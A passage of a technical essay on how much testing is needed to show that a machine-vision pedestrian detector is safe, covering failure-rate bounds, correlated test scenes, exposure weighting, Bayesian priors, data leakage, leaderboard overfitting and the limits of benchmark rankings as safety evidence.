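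Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by starting from the length of a failure-free run. An observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

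Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do that. If the fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

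Young (2020) disagrees in *Automated Driving System Safety*. He calculates that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles to validate a target for fatal crashes, while a fleet in Sweden needs 1.9 billion because fatal crashes are so rare there. But ten million miles without a death would rule out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the American average, so that result couldn't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

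The camera's miss rate isn't directly comparable with 10^-8 injuries per hour, because it is a rate per scene and most misses cause no harm, for example because the pedestrian stays on the pavement or the driver brakes. Suppose a car meets 20 scenes with pedestrians in an hour and the testers have shown that the camera misses at most one in 1,000. The camera could then miss up to 0.02 scenes per hour. To reach 10^-8 injuries per hour, no more than one miss in two million could lead to an injury. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that so few misses do.

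Faster computers have made it possible to run far more tests in simulation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the self-driving company Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini point out that when tests are cheap, what engineers can show is limited by how far they can trust the equipment that runs the tests and the program that decides whether each answer is correct. They add that the limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence, and that their earlier paper did not set a fixed number, as is commonly claimed.

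### Why thirty frames are not thirty tests

The formula (1 − p)^n multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the results are independent, and results on frames from the same video are not. If the manufacturer used 30 frames from each of its 3,000 scenes, it would have 90,000 images and could claim a failure rate below 0.0033 percent. But if the camera always succeeds or fails on all 30 frames of a scene together, the images provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent tests, and the claimed limit is 30 times too low.

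Scenes can also resemble each other. Willers and colleagues point out that developers often record at the same locations several times. Suppose the team had filmed its 3,000 scenes on only 150 drives, 20 on each. Scenes from one drive share a windscreen, a city and an evening's weather. Statisticians approximate the number of independent tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of scenes per drive and r is the correlation between results from the same drive. With r = 0.1, the 3,000 scenes are worth about 1,030, and a clean result supports a limit of 0.29 percent rather than 0.10. If all the scenes from a drive succeed or fail together, they are worth 150, and the limit is 2 percent.

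In a continuous drive, one failure can make the next more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this with two numbers, the overall probability of failure X and the probability Λ (lambda) that one failure is followed by another. Suppose X is 0.1 percent and Λ is 0.9, so failures come in runs of ten on average. A camera with these values has a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests, compared with 5 percent if its failures were independent. Passing all 3,000 would then support an upper limit on X of only about 1 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that independent failures would allow.

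Assuming independence can lead to overconfidence, though Salako and Zhao identify cases where it makes little difference. But a manufacturer can only find out how strongly its results are correlated by recording which drive, place and time each scene came from.

### From the test set to the road

A test set with enough independent scenes can still give the wrong failure rate if its mix of scenes differs from real traffic. Willers and colleagues warn that a test score applies to real use only if the test data come from the same distribution as the data in real use, so deliberately adding rare scenes biases the estimate. Safety testers still have good reasons to add them, and they can correct the estimate afterwards.

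To do so, they multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of real use, called its exposure, and add up the results. The camera missed pedestrians in 4 of 60 rainy night scenes and in 2 of the other 2,940. If rainy nights make up 5 percent of the scenes in use, the corrected rate is

0.05 × 6.67% + 0.95 × 0.068% = 0.40%,

twice the 0.2 percent in the test. The test rate was too low because only 2 percent of the test scenes showed rainy nights.

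When the team has added many scenes with a hazard, the correction lowers the estimated failure rate instead. Suppose another camera fails in 2 percent of foggy scenes and 0.1 percent of the rest. If fog makes up 30 percent of the test set but only 1 percent of driving, the average failure rate is 0.67 percent on the test set and 0.12 percent in use.

Manufacturers can estimate exposure from the logs of cars already on the road, which may record the time, place, speed and whether the wipers and headlamps are on. They can also combine weather records with traffic counts, or tag a random sample of recorded drives. All these methods have errors. For example, wipers also run when another car throws up spray, and test drivers don't drive like customers. Automatic tagging can introduce larger errors. The vision-language model that recognised only 9 percent of light fog at night would make this condition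 look about eleven times rarer than it is.

How common a condition is also depends on what is counted. Rainy nights may account for 5 percent of driving time but only 2 percent of encounters with pedestrians, because fewer people are out. The manufacturer needs the 2 percent figure to estimate what share of pedestrians the camera misses.

Errors in the exposure estimates change the camera's overall miss rate. If rainy nights make up 3 percent of use, the overall miss rate is 0.27 percent, and if they make up 8 percent, it is 0.60 percent. But uncertainty about the miss rate on those nights matters even more here. If that rate were 14.6 percent, the upper limit in the table, the overall miss rate would be about 0.80 percent.

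Weighting also can't correct a bias within a condition. If the team filmed all 60 rainy nights on well-lit main roads, multiplying the result for those nights by 5 percent doesn't show how the camera performs on dark side streets.

### Can a test set support any estimate at all?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this kind of bias is so hard to rule out that test sets have little statistical foundation in most domains. They start from a formula for the average squared difference between the accuracy in the test and the true accuracy:

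MSE = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ².

N is the number of images the system could ever be given, and n is the number in the test set. σ² is the variance of the results over all N images, which is at most 1/4 when each answer is right or wrong. The important quantity is ρ (rho), the correlation between an image being in the test set and the system getting it right. If the people who collect the images tend to choose easy ones, ρ is positive. E is the average over repeated collections of test images.

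In Goldman and Tsotsos's worked example, the test set contains half of all possible images and ρ² averages 0.01, a correlation of about 0.1, which social scientists consider small. The two middle factors then multiply to about 1, so the MSE is 0.01 × 1/4, or 0.0025. Its square root gives an error of up to about 5 percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would be about as accurate. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that testers must sample at least half of all images to be confident of an error within 5 points, which means 5 × 10^19 images if there are 10^20 in total.

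When n is less than half of N, ρ² can be at most n/(N − n). Putting this worst case into the formula cancels n, and the MSE can be as large as about σ², so the error could reach 50 points however many images the testers add. The testers also cannot estimate ρ from the test set, because they would need to know how the system performs on the images they left out.

Goldman and Tsotsos support this with an example from opinion research, in which a non-random survey of 250,000 people was only as accurate as a random sample of 10. They also cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had collected those sets in the same way as the originals.

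The formula is correct, but the conclusion about sampling half of all images doesn't follow from it. For 3,000 images out of 10^20, the paper's own limit on ρ² means that ρ can't be larger than 5.5 × 10^-9, so the correlation of 0.1 in the worked case is impossible. A random sample of that size typically has a ρ of about 10^-10, because even random choices slightly favour easy or hard images by chance. That gives an error of about 0.9 points. The worst possible sample has a correlation only 55 times larger. Whether a given ρ is small therefore depends on the size of the population, and can't be judged by a rule of thumb from the social sciences.

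Goldman and Tsotsos show that testers can't put a limit on the error by looking at the test set alone, but they don't show that the error is large. Engineers may find it easier to ask how much less likely the team was to film scenes that the camera fails on than other scenes. If those scenes were half as likely to enter the test set, a true failure rate of 0.4 percent would appear as about 0.2 percent, whether the world contains 10^20 images or 10^400. The team can look for reasons why such scenes might be underrepresented, such as drivers staying at home in bad weather.

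In some cases a manufacturer can also draw a random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that every X-ray taken in one hospital over a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, provided the images don't change much from year to year. A manufacturer with recorders in its customers' cars could choose moments of driving at random, without listing every possible image. The result would apply only to those cars and roads at that time, and only if the owners who agreed to the recording drive in much the same conditions as those who didn't. With even a few thousand such moments, the manufacturer could check the exposure figures and whether the hazard scenes resemble real ones.

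A random sample of this size still gives almost no information about failures that occur once in a million scenes. So for very low failure rates, Goldman and Tsotsos are right that a good test score isn't enough.

### Judging the reasons behind a decision

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on its accuracy. For example, a model that recognises a banana by its yellow colour and curved shape deserves more trust than one that recognises a ship by the water around it. They think nobody should deploy a model in a safety-critical domain until people can understand why it makes a given decision.

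Examining a network's reasons for its decisions is a good way to find shortcuts, such as a reliance on the stripes of a crossing, but it can't replace tests. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves call the standard of a reasonable decision process subjective, because people disagree about what counts as one. A detector might look for heads, legs and movement, as an engineer would hope, and still miss a man in front of a low sun because the sensor recorded only white. Examining its reasons also doesn't produce a failure rate. Finally, someone has to show that the method used to explain the network's decisions is accurate on new images, which also takes a test set. Goldman and Tsotsos raise the same objection to software that detects unfamiliar images.

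### Evidence from before the test

When test data is scarce, assessors can also use what engineers already know. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor states how likely each failure rate is before the test (the prior), then updates it with the results. If the test produces few or no failures, the outcome depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify an opinion about every possible rate.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

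In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor has confidence θ (theta) that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit p. If the system then passes n tests without failing, the worst prior puts the system either exactly at the goal or just beyond the required limit. The confidence that the system meets the limit is therefore at least

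θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the manufacturer must show that the camera fails in at most 0.1 percent of scenes, and its goal was 0.01 percent. The table shows how many failure-free scenes the manufacturer would need for 95 percent confidence.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Scenes without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

Without a prior, the zero-failure bound requires about 3,000 test images, although its 95 percent is a confidence level rather than a posterior probability. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the number of images needed, but a weakly held prior belief does not reduce it.

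The assessor has to justify the 80 percent, and Zhao and colleagues suggest doing so with simulations, proofs about simple safety software and the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini, in their 1993 paper, give a formula for using such a record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If three earlier cameras all met their goals, the chance is therefore 4/5, or 80 percent. The manufacturer would need to know that those cameras met their goals, and that a newly trained network is similar enough to count as the same kind of product.

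*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could reduce the testing that self-driving cars need to a feasible amount. That is plausible for moderate targets. But if the limit is 10^-8 failures per hour and the goal is 10^-9, an assessor who starts out 80 percent confident that the system meets the goal would still need about 170 million hours of testing.

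Salako and Zhao found that when test results are correlated, a long run of successes can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence unless it was high enough to begin with. Suppose a good camera fails at random in one scene in 10,000, and a bad one fails in one in 100, but its failures come only in extremely long runs. The good camera has a 74 percent chance of passing 3,000 consecutive tests, while the bad one may have a chance close to 99 percent. Passing them all therefore makes it slightly more likely that the camera being tested is the bad one. A few isolated failures would make long runs of failures less plausible, which helps explain their finding that in some situations a test with some failures gives more confidence than a test with none.

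### Putting the scenes where they help most

A manufacturer can also get a more precise estimate from the same number of scenes by filming more of them on rainy nights. The camera's estimated rate of 0.40 percent has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 0.17 percentage points. More than 90 percent of the variance comes from the 60 rainy nights, so filming more dry days would barely improve the estimate.

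In stratified sampling, testers divide the scenes into conditions and decide how many to collect in each. The best number is proportional to the condition's exposure multiplied by the spread of its results. For the camera, that gives about 1,000 rainy-night scenes and 2,000 others, and reduces the standard error to 0.07 points. A random sample would need about 8,600 scenes to reach the same standard error. The team has to estimate the miss rates in advance, but a small pilot test is usually enough for that.

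Importance sampling takes the idea further and suits simulators. Testers draw dangerous scenes far more often than they occur, then weight each failure by the scene's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in front of a low sun in one of every 100,000 real scenes. The testers make this happen in 500 of 1,000 simulated scenes, and the camera misses the child in 30 of those 500, or 6 percent. The failure rate from this cause in real use is 6 percent of 1/100,000, or 6 in 10 million. Testers would need about 50 million scenes of ordinary driving to see 30 such misses.

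The method depends on knowing which scenes are dangerous and how often they occur. If the camera failed in one of the 500 ordinary scenes, that failure would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, over 3,000 times as much as all 30 times it missed the child combined. A kind of scene that the simulator never produces adds nothing to the estimate, even if the camera would always fail on it.

Engineers use a similar technique on machines, called accelerated testing. They increase heat or load until parts break, then calculate how long the parts would last under normal conditions. Goldman and Tsotsos object that the method works only if engineers understand why the product fails, and that a network probably has many interacting causes of failure. Their objection applies to any prediction of results in light fog from results in dense fog, but less to importance sampling, where testers run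 the actual scenes and change only how often each occurs.

### Adding a second sensor

If two sensors rarely fail together, a system that uses both can be safe even if each fails often enough for its failure rate to be measured. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that vote on every answer, each wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about three times in 10^12 runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 10^8 hours. If they always fail at the same moments, it would fail about once in 280 hours.

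Experiments give little support for the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard and that the other versions may fail too.

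The same effect appears with the invented camera. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second sensor with the same failure rates, 6.67 percent on rainy nights and 0.068 percent otherwise, and the two fail independently of each other within each condition. Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.40% × 0.40%, or 0.0016 percent. But nearly all the joint failures happen on rainy nights, and the correct figure is

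0.05 × (6.67%)² + 0.95 × (0.068%)² = 0.022%,

The joint failure rate would be 14 times higher. Spray or a dark coat that affects both sensors directly would raise it further. To support a joint failure rate of 0.022 percent, the manufacturer would need to record about 13,500 scenes with both sensors and find no joint failures.

Butler and Finelli show how easily testing can mislead an engineer about whether versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate several hundred times too low.

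### When to stop

The zero-failure test can reject good cameras. If the limit is 0.1 percent, a camera that fails in only 0.05 percent of scenes still has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 scenes. A manufacturer that wants to avoid rejecting such cameras has to plan a longer test that allows some failures. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a camera meets the 0.1 percent limit takes about 4,700 scenes with one failure allowed, 6,300 with two and 11,800 with six.

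The testers must choose one of these plans before they start. Suppose they intend to stop at 3,000 images, see one failure, and continue to 4,700, hoping to see no more. A camera exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent. With three such extensions, it reaches about 11 percent. The testers can plan to check the results along the way, but they need a stricter standard for passing at each check to keep the total risk of passing such a camera at 5 percent.

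Repairs raise a similar problem. If the developers fix the causes of the six misses and the camera then passes all 3,000 scenes, the zero-failure bound doesn't apply, because they chose the changes with those scenes in mind. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures gives confidence that it hasn't.

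Each round of repairs also tends to bring less improvement, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, making the average time between failures 3.7 times longer took almost 12 times as much testing. The manufacturer should therefore budget for new scenes for each version of the camera, including enough rainy nights to test whether that weakness has gone.

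## Running the test, and what a leaderboard rank says about safety

Before testing the next version of the camera on new scenes, the manufacturer has to decide who may see them, how often anyone may run the test, and what happens to the results. If the developers have trained on similar images, or can repeat the test until they like the score, the camera can score well without detecting more pedestrians on the road.

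### The steps in order

Before seeing any results, the testers write down the software version, network weights and camera settings they will test, and the confidence above which a box counts as a detection. At this stage they also define a miss, choose the scores, and set a pass mark for the whole test set and for each important subset.

The rules should also cover missing results. If the software crashes on ten dark scenes and the testers leave those out, the score goes up, so a scene without an output has to count as a miss. In *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) examined 150 medical imaging challenges, contests where teams attempt the same task on the same images. For 82 percent of the tasks, the organisers did not say how they handled missing results.

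Next, the testers make sure that no test scene shares a place, a period or a recording drive with the training images. Then they withhold the correct labels. WildDash publishes its test images without these labels, and it doesn't display results on those images, because developers could use the results to work out the labels. Developers could still label the images themselves and train on them, but WildDash treats this as cheating, removes the entry and may ban the team.

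The manufacturer can avoid this problem by withholding the images too. The developers then hand over a finished program, and the testers run it. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports that medical challenges have moved in this direction. Until 2021, more than 70 percent of tasks each year required teams to submit results, but in 2023, 75 percent required the algorithm or its code. In one such contest, described in *Learn2Reg 2024* (2025), the organisers ran the teams' final algorithms on hidden test data.

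The testers should also limit the number of runs. WildDash allows three submissions and asks developers to submit only finished systems, not to use the benchmark for tuning. It archives older results after some months, which frees their slots. WildDash also requires developers to treat all frames the same way. The Robust Vision Challenge, which ranks systems across several benchmarks, extends this rule by requiring each team to use the same model and settings for all the benchmarks. Cityscapes' *Robust Vision Challenge 2020* says that the benchmarks differ in whether they show indoor or outdoor scenes, real or synthetic images, and sunshine or bad weather. Requiring the same settings makes sense for safety, since nobody in a car will change the camera's settings when it starts to rain.

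Testers should record every run, including failures. Trying several versions, like extending a test, gives a bad camera more chances to pass, and someone who sees only the pass can't tell how many other versions failed. WildDash keeps valid public results even if a team asks it to delete them, though it will remove the team's name if there is a good reason.

Finally, the testers replace scenes the developers have studied. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. But developers need to see failures to fix them, so the manufacturer should keep two collections, one open to the developers and one closed. When the camera fails on a closed scene and the developers study it, that scene moves to the open collection, and the testers film a new one with the same hazards.

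### When the training data contain the test

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. The simplest case is an image that appears in both the training and test sets, but putting two frames from one video in different sets can be almost as bad.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. One had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70 percent to training and 30 percent to evaluation. If the images come from continuous video at ten frames a second, about 91 percent of the evaluation frames will be a tenth of a second away from a training frame. The network can do well on those frames by memorising the street.

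All six engineers who prepared data or built and tested models had come across leakage, either at work or in earlier projects. The two system designers and two verification engineers said they had never come across a specific example in their own work, which is worrying because verification engineers are supposed to catch what developers overlook. The engineers who had found leaks at work said they found them long before production. But the study covers only one company, and the interviewees could not report leaks they hadn't noticed.

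Some engineers had become suspicious because a score was too good, for example on a kind of scene for which they had little training data. They also described two direct checks. Software can compare the visual features of all images and flag nearly identical pairs, and GPS data can show which images come from the same place. The testers of the invented camera need both, because an image comparison can easily miss recordings of the same place when the pictures look different. One engineer had found such recordings, in which the same location was driven in opposite directions.

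Recent audits of public datasets show that leakage is common but its effect varies. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines six datasets of computer programs converted into images, which are used to train networks to recognize malware. In four of them, many test images had a near-copy in the training data, and removing the duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points. Accuracy didn't fall measurably in the two with little or no leakage. By contrast, *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain scans, found heavy contamination, but removing it left the score unchanged. This doesn't prove that the score was sound, since the remaining test scans may resemble the training scans in ways that a search for duplicates doesn't detect.

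A leaked test set can also stay in use after someone has reported the leak. The developers of SlideChat, a model that answers questions about tissue samples, noticed that a test set overlapped with their training data and made a filtered version of it. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) lists five later models whose developers reported results on the unfiltered set as external validation, without mentioning the overlap.

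A test set can have several defects at once. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a widely used collection of scanned documents from litigation. About 35 percent of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, and about 10.5 percent of the labels are wrong. Most documents also carry an identification code added during the litigation, and a program that uses only these codes classifies 69 percent of the documents correctly. Each of these defects changes a model's accuracy by several points, whereas successive versions of a leading model differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points. The ranking of the top models is therefore weak evidence of which one reads documents best.

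### Networks trained on the web

Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained on a huge number of web images, then train it further on their own data. They may keep their own training and test recordings completely separate and still not know whether the original training included a public test set.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images, for the test images of well-known benchmarks. It found identical or nearly identical copies of 4.6 percent of the test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 10.7 percent of those from OpenImages. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers set a strict threshold for a match to avoid false ones. In a trial, that threshold caught only 16 percent of the copies they had cropped, rotated or recoloured.

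They then used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to test a network trained on LAION. It classified 67.7 percent of the 2,281 leaked images correctly and 53.5 percent of the others. Some of this gap may arise because frequently copied pictures are easier to recognize. The leaked images raised the overall score by only about 0.6 points because there were so few of them. That increase is small compared with the network's error rate, but it could decide first place in a close contest.

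Leakage can also lower a score. In ImageNet, 778 validation images appear in the training data under a different label. A network trained on ImageNet got 29 percent of them right, compared with 80 percent of all validation images, apparently because it had memorized the training labels.

Withholding test labels helps only while they stay secret. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers of two influential contests, PASCAL VOC and the ImageNet challenge, eventually released their test labels, and that ImageNet's later got into the training data of other models. The organisers of the 2020 VIPriors segmentation challenge banned pre-trained networks. A ban protects the comparison, but a manufacturer that imposed one would give up a useful technique. The manufacturer can instead film its own test scenes after the developers have obtained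 the pre-trained network, and never publish them.

### How coin flips climb a leaderboard

A developer can overfit to a test set without seeing the answers, because each score reveals a little about them. Suppose a leaderboard uses the manufacturer's 3,000 scenes, and entries only have to say whether each one shows a pedestrian. If a developer decides every answer by flipping a coin, the entry will get about 1,500 right, typically give or take 27.

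The developer submits many such entries and keeps those that score above 50 percent. These average about 1,522 right answers, so each does slightly better than a coin flip on these particular scenes. The developer then combines them by majority vote on each scene, so that the errors largely cancel out and the small advantages add up.

With k entries and n scenes, the developer keeps about k/2 entries, each of which is right on a given scene with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. The majority is then right with a probability of about

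Φ(0.56 × √(k/n)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function.

| Coin-flip entries | Score of the combined entry on the leaderboard | Score on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 71% | 50% |

The combined entry contains no information about what a pedestrian looks like. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) simulated this attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels and found the same result. The score rose steadily on those labels but stayed near 50 percent on another 8,000. Developers who try hundreds of settings and keep whichever scores best get a milder version of the same effect.

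Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits which scores a leaderboard reveals. When a new entry beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, the leaderboard shows the new score. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, and the developer learns only that the new entry wasn't clearly better. In the version they recommend for practical use, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two entries.

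For coin-flip entries on 3,000 scenes, that margin is about 1.3 points. If the first entry scores 50 percent, about one in 13 later entries beats it by that much. The best score typically rises to 51.7 percent, and only about one in 1,900 further entries would beat that by the margin. After 3,000 entries, the leaderboard would typically show about 53 percent, and the developer would have only two or three entries to combine. The possible error grows with the square root of the number of entries on an ordinary leaderboard, but only with a power of the logarithm of that number under the Ladder.

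The Ladder can still fail on small test sets. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive attack that causes severe overfitting on such sets, because the exact value of each new best score reveals too much about the test data. The paper proposes publishing a partly random estimate of the score instead.

Small subsets are a particular problem for safety tests because these tests should report results for each hazard. If the testers published a separate score for the 60 rainy nights, a developer could reach nearly 60 percent on them with ten entries of random guesses. The manufacturer should therefore give detailed results freely on the open collection but rarely on the closed one. WildDash publishes results by hazard, so its limit of three submissions is a sensible precaution.

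### What happened on real benchmarks

Researchers have used some test sets for many years, so overfitting should be visible if it is common. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs. They took images from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new images.

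| | Best model, original test | Same model, new test | Drop across all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 3 to 15 points |
| ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 11 to 14 points |

Every model did worse, but the order hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet set came third on the new one, with the same rounded score as the new leader. Recht and colleagues argue that overfitting is an unlikely cause. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made them lose more. They lost less. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. (*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* cites the drops as a sign of overfitting, which is the opposite of what Recht and colleagues concluded.)

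"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that its new test images were slightly harder than the originals. Choosing only the easiest candidate images reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. So a small difference in how people select images changed the best model's accuracy by about 11 points.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle shows teams their scores on one part of the test data, then chooses the winner using another part that stays secret until the end. Teams that had overfitted to the first part would score higher on it than on the secret part. In most contests the two scores were close, and any overfitting among the best entries usually amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

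One of the few exceptions was a contest with only 90 public test cases. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. A safety test can easily have the same weaknesses if one subset has only 60 rainy nights, or if its 3,000 scenes come from a few drives. Kaggle also splits its test data at random, so both parts share any bias in how the organisers collected the data, and comparing results on the two parts can't reveal it.

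Researchers have proposed several reasons why reuse does less harm than the coin-flip example suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that submitted models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions have the effect of far fewer independent ones. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that the attack becomes much harder when there are many possible classes. The manufacturer can't count on this protection, because its test has only two classes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", while ImageNet has 1,000.

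This evidence is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better. But safety depends on the failure rate itself, which nearly tripled for the best CIFAR-10 model, from 1.6 percent on the old images to 4.5 percent on the new ones. The invented camera missed one in 300 pedestrians in its test. If a new set of scenes raised its miss rate by the same factor, it would miss about one in 107. It might still rank ahead of every competitor, because their miss rates would probably rise too.

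### Winners that change with the scoring

The order of systems isn't always stable either, especially when a contest has few test cases. Maier-Hein and colleagues recalculated the rankings for all the segmentation contests in their field from 2015, where the task was typically to outline an organ or a tumour. A common score, the Hausdorff distance, measures the largest gap between the predicted outline and the true one. A variant ignores the worst 5 percent of the gaps. In one contest, the algorithm that came last of ten under the Hausdorff distance came first under the variant, presumably because the variant left out a few very large errors. Those errors may be the ones that matter for a tool that guides a scalpel.

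Ranking teams by their average score sometimes gave a different order from ranking them on each case and then averaging the ranks. Using the median instead of the mean also changed some rankings, as did using a different expert's reference outlines. Where several experts had outlined the same images, the researchers compared the rankings based on each pair of experts' outlines. When teams were scored with the Hausdorff distance, the rankings differed in 46 percent of these comparisons.

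They also drew new sets of test cases at random from the existing ones, a method called bootstrapping, to see how much the rankings depended on the particular cases. The winner stayed the same in only 21 percent of the tasks under the most common segmentation score and in 11 percent under the Hausdorff distance. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if the organisers had left out one particular test case, which differed from team to team. The median task in the 150 challenges had just 20 test cases.

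A large test set doesn't always make a ranking reliable. Blum and Hardt compared the top ten entries in a Kaggle contest on 8,400 private test images. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only two of the other nine differed significantly from the leader.

Maier-Hein and colleagues list 53 things that organisers should report about a challenge. MICCAI, the field's main conference for such challenges, asked organisers for 40 of them in its 2018 submission form. These include whether teams may use extra training data, whether the organisers may compete, who annotated the test cases, why the organisers chose a score, how they calculate ranks and whether they test differences for significance. In the challenges up to 2016, organisers justified their choice of score in 23 percent of the tasks and reported statistical tests in 6 percent. Organisers who fill in the form have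 to make these choices before they see the results, though the choices may still be poor.

Some practices have improved. The challenges that Reinke and colleagues studied, held between 2018 and 2023, had a median of 102 test cases. The organisers of *OncoReg* (2025) chose test cases that differ in image quality, noise and patient anatomy, included at least one particularly hard case, and accounted for statistical significance in the ranking. But 70 percent of the tasks in Reinke and colleagues' study used data from the United States, and only 26 percent came with information on the patients' ages. A hospital in Kenya would have little reason to assume that a winning model works equally well on its patients.

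### "It ranks first, so it is safe"

*Winning the CVPR Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2018), a post by the street-image company Mapillary, describes the company's success in the Robust Vision Challenge. It links the result to the need for autonomous cars to handle different kinds of data robustly. A reader could easily conclude that the winning model is safe to drive with, but the post doesn't claim this, and the conclusion depends on several assumptions.

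The top-ranked system may still not be safe enough to use, because a rank compares systems with each other, not with a safety limit. Goldman and Tsotsos note that the best ImageNet classifiers fail on about one image in 100, even when they are allowed five guesses. They add that a classifier with one failure in 100 million images would still be unusable if the limit were one in a billion. A system can also move up the ranking without becoming any safer, because a better competitor withdraws.

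The argument also requires an average score to apply in all conditions, but the model that scored 29.8 overall on WildDash scored only 17.0 in strongly overexposed frames.

Even a win across several benchmarks may not carry over to new streets. Xiao, Xu and colleagues won the segmentation part of the 2022 Robust Vision Challenge with a single model that came first on every required benchmark. That is impressive, because a model tuned to one dataset often does poorly on others. But they had trained it on images from nine datasets, including Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas and WildDash2, which also supplied test images for the contest. The result shows that one network can handle many kinds of images when it is trained on examples of each, but not how well it would work with a new camera behind a different windscreen, in a city that none of the datasets include.

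A leaderboard also tests only one component. With the hypothetical camera, the car brakes only after three consecutive detections, which a score for single images doesn't measure. A better detection score can even come with worse driving. Liao and colleagues found that the version of SparseDrive with the lower detection score collided less often.

Finally, the argument assumes that the score remains as informative about safety once developers compete for it. If a benchmark contains no scenes with a low sun, a team that spends two months on that problem gains nothing in the ranking, while a rival that uses the time to draw more accurate outlines around parked cars moves up. The ranking then draws work away from a serious hazard, even though neither team has cheated or overfitted.

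Each assumption may hold in a particular case, but the manufacturer would need separate evidence for it: a failure rate with an upper limit, results for each hazard, scenes from the camera's own operational design domain, and tests of the whole braking system. A manufacturer with that evidence no longer needs the rank. First place is still a good reason to shortlist a detector, since a system that does well on varied and difficult images is more likely to do well elsewhere than one that doesn't.

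### What challenges do well

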